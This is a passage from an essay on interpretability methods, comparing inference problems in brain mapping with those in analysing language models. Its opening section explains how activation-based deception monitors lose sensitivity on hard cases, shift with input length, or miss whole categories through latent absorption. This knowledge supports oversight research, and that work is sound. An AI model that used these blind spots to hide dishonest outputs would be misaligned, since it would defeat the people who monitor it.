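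A monitor reads activations and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Suppose its scores for honest and dishonest outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of honest outputs cause an alarm. With an AUROC of 0.99 on easy cases, the monitor catches 95% of dishonest outputs. If the AUROC falls to 0.82 on harder cases, it catches about 36%. At 0.57, the AUROC for going from two cities to five, it catches about 8%, hardly more than the 5% false alarm rate.

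The monitor's output wouldn't reveal this drop, because it would contain few alarms, as it also does when a model is honest. The threshold is another weakness. Harder inputs are usually longer, and if length shifts all the scores, the false alarm rate will change even when the AUROC doesn't.

A monitor built on an autoencoder's latent can fail more selectively. For example, a latent for deception might be inactive on insurance fraud because a more specific fraud latent has absorbed those cases. If insurance fraud makes up 2% of the test cases, missing all of them lowers the overall detection rate by only two percentage points. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on latents as classifiers where missed cases matter, as they do with deception.

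The results with trivia questions suggest that adding easy examples is unlikely to help. Training on varied domains helps more, and Ying and colleagues recommend it, though they caution that it may still miss new kinds of deception. They tested their combined probe on domains it had been trained on, so its good scores don't show how it would do on others. Developers therefore need labelled hard cases, at least for testing. They can also train a probe directly on the hard cases and compare it with the monitor. If the new probe does much better, the information is present and the monitor is using the wrong direction. If it does no better, there may be nothing for a linear probe to detect at that layer and token, in which case more training data won't help.

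A monitor may also need new tests when the model changes. Ying and colleagues compared three Llama models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In all three, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were worse at detecting answers changed to please a user after this training. For the two largest models, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in one and 0.59 in the other. The researchers trained new probes for each version, so a developer who kept the old probe might see a larger drop.

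## Which inferences from brain mapping hold for artificial networks

Brain researchers have long argued over what follows from finding that a region matters for a task. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, think interpretability researchers are running into many of the same problems without using that experience. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also start from neuroscience and set out what each kind of evidence can and can't support.

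### What a located part leaves unexplained

According to Vilas and colleagues, many researchers treat a behaviour as explained once they have found a component that affects it. On a standard philosophical account, an explanation also has to state what each part does and how the parts work together to produce the behaviour. Without this, researchers can easily assign a component the wrong function.

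Their main example is the recall of facts, such as the capital of France. Researchers had located such facts in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but Hase and colleagues then showed that locating a fact in a layer doesn't mean that changing the layer will edit the fact effectively. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the earlier researchers may have misjudged what the layers do because nobody had spelled out the steps from question to answer. They recommend describing an ability at four levels:

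- the task, which here is to supply the missing attribute when given a subject (France) and a relation (capital);
- an algorithm, for example one that boosts the attributes linked to the subject, to the relation and to both, adds up the boosts and picks the highest;
- the basic operations, such as a memory that detects a pattern and returns the information stored with it;
- the components that carry out these operations, such as MLP layers.

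The levels constrain one another. If the MLP layers can't perform the proposed operation, for instance, the algorithm has to change. Vilas and colleagues say something similar happened in speech research, where scientists had long known where the relevant brain circuits were but understood them better only after proposing what steps the circuits carry out.

An explanation that divides a mechanism into steps may still fail on new inputs. Vilas and colleagues cite the indirect-object circuit as a good example of such an explanation, but its algorithm gives no answer when both names appear twice, even though GPT-2 Small usually gets those sentences right. They also recommend severe tests, which would probably expose an explanation if it were wrong. Repeating both names was such a test, but using more sentences from the original template would not have been.

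Hu, Jiang and colleagues break the problem into questions that need different evidence. Researchers should ask whether neurons, heads or larger patterns are the right things to study, whether the model uses the information they contain, what operation each part performs, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same when conditions change. Every answer also depends on the measurement method.

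They reason that evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many visual areas, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people will categorise it, so information can be present without being used. An intervention can show that the system uses the information, but several explanations of what a component does may predict the same drop in performance. To choose between them, researchers have to state the proposed operation and work out which later quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same.

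Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while its components change. In the example with the extra "Mary", the heads stayed the same even though the algorithm was no longer adequate. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that either the components or the algorithm will stay the same, which fits their advice to test this. Both papers are conceptual, though, and neither tests its rules experimentally.

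### Inferring the function from the activity

Imaging studies usually show that area Z becomes active when people perform process X. A reverse inference concludes that people must be performing X because Z is active and earlier studies found it active during X. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that this is a logical fallacy unless Z is active only during X. One of his examples is a rat study that found more activity in the striatum when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

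The inference can still provide some evidence. By Bayes' theorem,

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

Poldrack estimated these quantities for Broca's area from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8%). Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a task engages language should therefore raise this to 69% on seeing the area active. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, which counts as weak evidence by the usual convention. Starting from 20%, the result would be only 36%. Smaller regions were more informative, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. (The neurons that Han and colleagues found were also more specific to a domain when they kept fewer of them.)

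Using a component's activation to monitor a network is a reverse inference, so this problem applies fully to networks. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of deceptive outputs and 1% of honest ones. Seeing it active then multiplies the odds of deception by 90. But if one output in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 8% of the outputs that activate the feature will be deceptive. If the feature is active on 5% of honest outputs when the questions are hard, that share falls below 2% on hard questions, even though the feature is still active on 90% of deceptive outputs.

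Ablation can show that a component matters on the inputs tested, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the monitor has only an activation on a new input to go on. Researchers can estimate selectivity much better in a network than in a brain, however, because they can record the component's activations on millions of texts, which have to include hard ones, instead of relying on published studies.

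### Adding one step to a task

Researchers might look for the brain regions that retrieve an object's name by scanning people while they name objects and while they only recognise them, then subtracting the activity in the second task from the activity in the first. This method assumes that adding a step to a task leaves the other steps unchanged, which is called pure insertion. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (Friston, Price and colleagues, 1996) argues that this assumption is not valid for the brain. In the paper's example, retrieving a name also changed activity in the inferotemporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects.

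When the assumption fails, the subtraction combines two effects:

response to A and B together − response to A alone = effect of B + interaction of A and B

Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, recommend a factorial design, which varies the two steps independently. The interaction is then

(both − A alone) − (B alone − neither)

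Subtraction has the same problem in transformers, even though the residual stream is a sum, because what each component adds depends on what earlier components have written. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 if step A is present and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for step B. The neuron's activation is 1 when both steps are present and 0 otherwise. Subtracting its activation with A alone from its activation with both steps gives 1, so the neuron appears to respond to B, but its activation with B alone is 0. The interaction is the effect of adding B when A is present minus the effect of adding B when A is absent. Here it is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, which accounts for the entire response.

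In the indirect-object circuit, a second mention of "Mary" changed where head 8.6 attended, so an existing step changed. Pure insertion is therefore no safer an assumption in a network than in a brain, but it is much easier to check. Researchers can run all four conditions and compare every activation. Unlike in a brain-imaging experiment, they can also add the new step while holding an old component at its previous output, which separates what the new step contributes directly from what it does by changing the old component.

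### More than one way to do a task

A system is degenerate, in the biological sense, if structurally different parts can do the same job. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why degeneracy is hard to detect. Suppose either of two brain systems is enough for a task. If both are active in healthy people, a scan can't show that one would be enough. A patient who has lost one system may still perform normally, which hides what the lost system could do. Price and Friston propose alternating between scans and studies of brain damage. Researchers would scan patients who can still do the task, identify the systems they now rely on, and see what happens when people lose those systems as well.

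Self-repair presents the same problem in language models, and Gong and colleagues used much the same procedure. They ablated the name-movers, found the heads that compensated, and then ablated both groups. Hu, Jiang and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice, in which researchers briefly silenced an area involved in planning a movement while the mouse waited to make it. Activity recovered quickly after they silenced the area in one hemisphere, because either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, but it had not recovered by the end of the wait when they silenced both sides.

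Degeneracy therefore applies to networks as well. Researchers can search for it far more thoroughly in networks than in brains, but they can't test every combination of components. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, which is manageable. The 5,120 heads of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, however, form about 13 million pairs, and a backup mechanism might involve dozens of heads and neurons.

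The effect of losing a brain region can also depend on whether other circuits have had time to adapt. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a region disrupted singing at once, because it disturbed circuits downstream, while birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recovered their song. Ablation in a network always resembles the sudden silencing, because later layers receive unfamiliar input and have no chance to adapt. The closest equivalent to permanent damage would be to ablate a head and continue training. A quick recovery would suggest that the model could do without the head, although training might also have built a replacement.

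Degeneracy can also make a model seem to use a component only for hard problems. If a backup is good enough for easy problems but not for hard ones, ablating the main component will reduce performance only on the hard ones, even though the component does the same work on both.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to a combination of conditions, such as a certain picture during a certain task. According to Hu, Jiang and colleagues, a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues excluded the neurons in the prefrontal cortex that were selective for individual task variables and found that the activity of the remaining neurons still revealed those variables. A search for neurons selective for a single variable would have missed this information.

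Mixed selectivity can make a neuron appear to change its role. Here are the activations of an invented neuron:

| | Small numbers | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | 0 |
| Subtraction | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a neuron responds to addition when the numbers are small and to subtraction when they are large. Researchers who tested it only with small numbers would call it an addition neuron, and those who used only large numbers would call it a subtraction neuron. If they averaged over both, they would find no preference and probably discard it. But the neuron follows the same rule in every case, and a later layer that also has information about the size of the numbers could use it to work out the operation. Friston and Price (2001), in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, argue more broadly that the function of any neuron or area in the brain depends on context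 and that its responses can represent different things at different times.

This problem also arises in artificial networks, and may be worse there because many features have to share a limited number of dimensions. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, found a neuron for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, which combines an operation with a range. Some single units seem to have a stable meaning, however. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite one study in which changing interpretable units altered the model's output, but another in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

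They conclude that the choice of unit is a hypothesis and suggest testing it at neighbouring levels. Researchers who find a selective neuron can check whether the rest of the population carries out the computation without it, and those who find a pattern across a population can check whether a few neurons are enough to explain it. The latents of a sparse autoencoder need the same testing, because autoencoders trained from different starting points can learn different individual latents, although together these tend to cover similar directions.

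### Activity, oxygen and effort

Brain imaging also has difficulties that network researchers don't share. Reading a stronger fMRI signal as more neural activity assumes that blood flow increases by more than oxygen use does. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, tested this in 40 people. Besides the usual fMRI signal, they measured blood flow and the fraction of oxygen that the tissue extracts, and calculated

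oxygen use = blood flow × fraction extracted × oxygen content of arterial blood

In about 40% of the voxels where the fMRI signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. During mental arithmetic, this happened in 31% of the voxels with a stronger signal and 66% of those with a weaker one. When demand changed in these voxels, the tissue mostly extracted a different share of the oxygen from the blood, and blood flow changed less than the standard account predicts. On average, though, regions with a stronger signal used more oxygen.

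The 40% figure is in dispute. A reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty in metabolic estimates*, attributes it mainly to noise, since 77% of voxels had no statistically significant change in oxygen use. One of its reviewers replied that a non-significant change could mean either that oxygen use didn't change or that there was too little data to detect a change, and that the reanalysis can't distinguish the two. Separately, *Task-evoked deactivations* reports that glucose use rose during a task in some regions where the fMRI signal stayed the same or fell, which is further evidence that a weaker signal is hard to interpret.

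If weaker signals are less reliable, the evidence that the multiple-demand network responds to difficulty is fairly reliable, because it consists mostly of increases in activity. The reported decreases are more doubtful, both in the default mode network and in the attention region that became less active during harder judgements about meaning.

Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, but activations don't measure how much computation the network is doing. A standard transformer performs the same number of operations for every token, and a neuron takes as much computation when its output is 0 as when it is 5. Neurons in the brain use more energy when they fire more, so the brain saves energy by keeping them quiet when they aren't needed, but ordinary training gives a transformer no comparable benefit for keeping unneeded parts inactive. An attention head can't switch off in the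 usual sense, because its attention weights always add up to 1.

Unlike in the brain, more activity in an artificial network is therefore not a sign of more effort. This weakens the case for finding a multiple-demand network in a language model by comparing its activity on hard and easy problems, as in the reasoning localiser. The number of tokens a model writes before answering corresponds more closely to effort.

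### Four conditions for one ablation

A factorial design with two functions, each tested at an easy and a hard level, can separate a component's function from the difficulty of the task. The accuracies below are invented, for an intact model and for the same model with one of two attention heads, P or Q, ablated.

| Task | Intact | Without P | Without Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sums | 96% | 92% | 86% |
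| Hard sums | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Easy grammar | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Hard grammar | 80% | 60% | 78% |

Suppose researchers ablate head P and test the model only on hard sums and easy grammar. The model loses 20 points on sums and 4 on grammar, so P looks like an arithmetic head. They then test easy and hard versions of both tasks, and find that the model loses 4 points on either easy task and 20 on either hard one. The loss depends on the difficulty of the task and is the same for arithmetic and grammar. P might do something that every hard task needs, or hard tasks might simply leave the model with less margin for error, so that any damage lowers its scores more.

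Removing Q costs 10 points on easy sums and 30 on hard ones, but only 2 on grammar at either level. The interaction between function and difficulty is

(loss on hard sums − loss on easy sums) − (loss on hard grammar − loss on easy grammar)

which is (30 − 10) − (2 − 2) = 20 for Q and (20 − 4) − (20 − 4) = 0 for P. Q matters more as sums get harder but not as grammar does, which is good evidence that it contributes to arithmetic in particular. An interaction isn't essential, however. If removing a head cost 20 points on both kinds of sum and none on grammar, the interaction would be zero, but the evidence for an arithmetic function would still be strong, and the head would seem to matter equally at both levels.

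Floor and ceiling effects can create or hide these patterns. Suppose the logit difference varies between prompts along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the model is right whenever the difference is above 0. Now remove a head that contributes exactly 2 to the logit difference on every prompt:

| Task | Average logit difference | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
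| Easy sums | 6 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2 |
| Hard sums | 2 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34 |
| Easy grammar | 6 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2 |
| Hard grammar | 5 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6 |

The interaction is (34 − 2) − (6 − 2) = 28 points, although the head does the same thing in every condition. It arises because even the hard grammar task was easy enough that the model could lose 2 units of logit difference and still answer correctly. At the other extreme, a model that scores 30% on four-option questions is only 5 points above chance, so ablating even an essential component may appear to do little.

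Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting logit differences as well as accuracy, and by choosing difficulty levels at which the intact model is well above chance but still makes errors. They should also match the two functions for accuracy at each level, although the sorting experiment by Smith and colleagues showed that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal demand. Using five or six levels would show the trend better than using two. It would also be worth ablating random components of similar size, and looking for a component with the opposite pattern, to rule out the possibility that grammar is just more resistant to damage.

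The studies of language models discussed so far have used parts of this design. Han and colleagues compared many functions without varying difficulty, and AlKhamissi and colleagues varied difficulty in mathematics but not in the social tasks. Comparing many functions while varying the difficulty of each would require little more than a suitable set of questions.

### Whether stronger causal tests make the comparison unnecessary

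Someone who works only on artificial networks could argue that they need little from brain mapping. Much of the caution in neuroscience comes from having to infer function from an indirect signal, whereas network researchers can intervene on any component. Vilas and colleagues themselves call artificial networks more accessible than brains. Researchers discovered backup heads by experimenting on language models, without a theory of brain damage. The contrast localiser, the most direct borrowing from brain imaging, often selected units that mattered no more than random ones for reasoning and social tasks.

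This is a good reason to use better methods than imaging when they are available, but a less convincing reason to ignore the problems of inference. The experiments on songbirds and mice were causal too, and still left researchers with competing accounts of what a region does. Greater precision also doesn't show that a result holds for other inputs. When Rai and colleagues patched connections directly instead of estimating their effects, the circuit for names still failed on letters.

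The reply is stronger against using brain maps as predictions. The multiple-demand network in the human brain is a reason to look for something similar in a language model, but it isn't evidence that the model has one, especially since the model has no comparable need to save energy on easy tasks.
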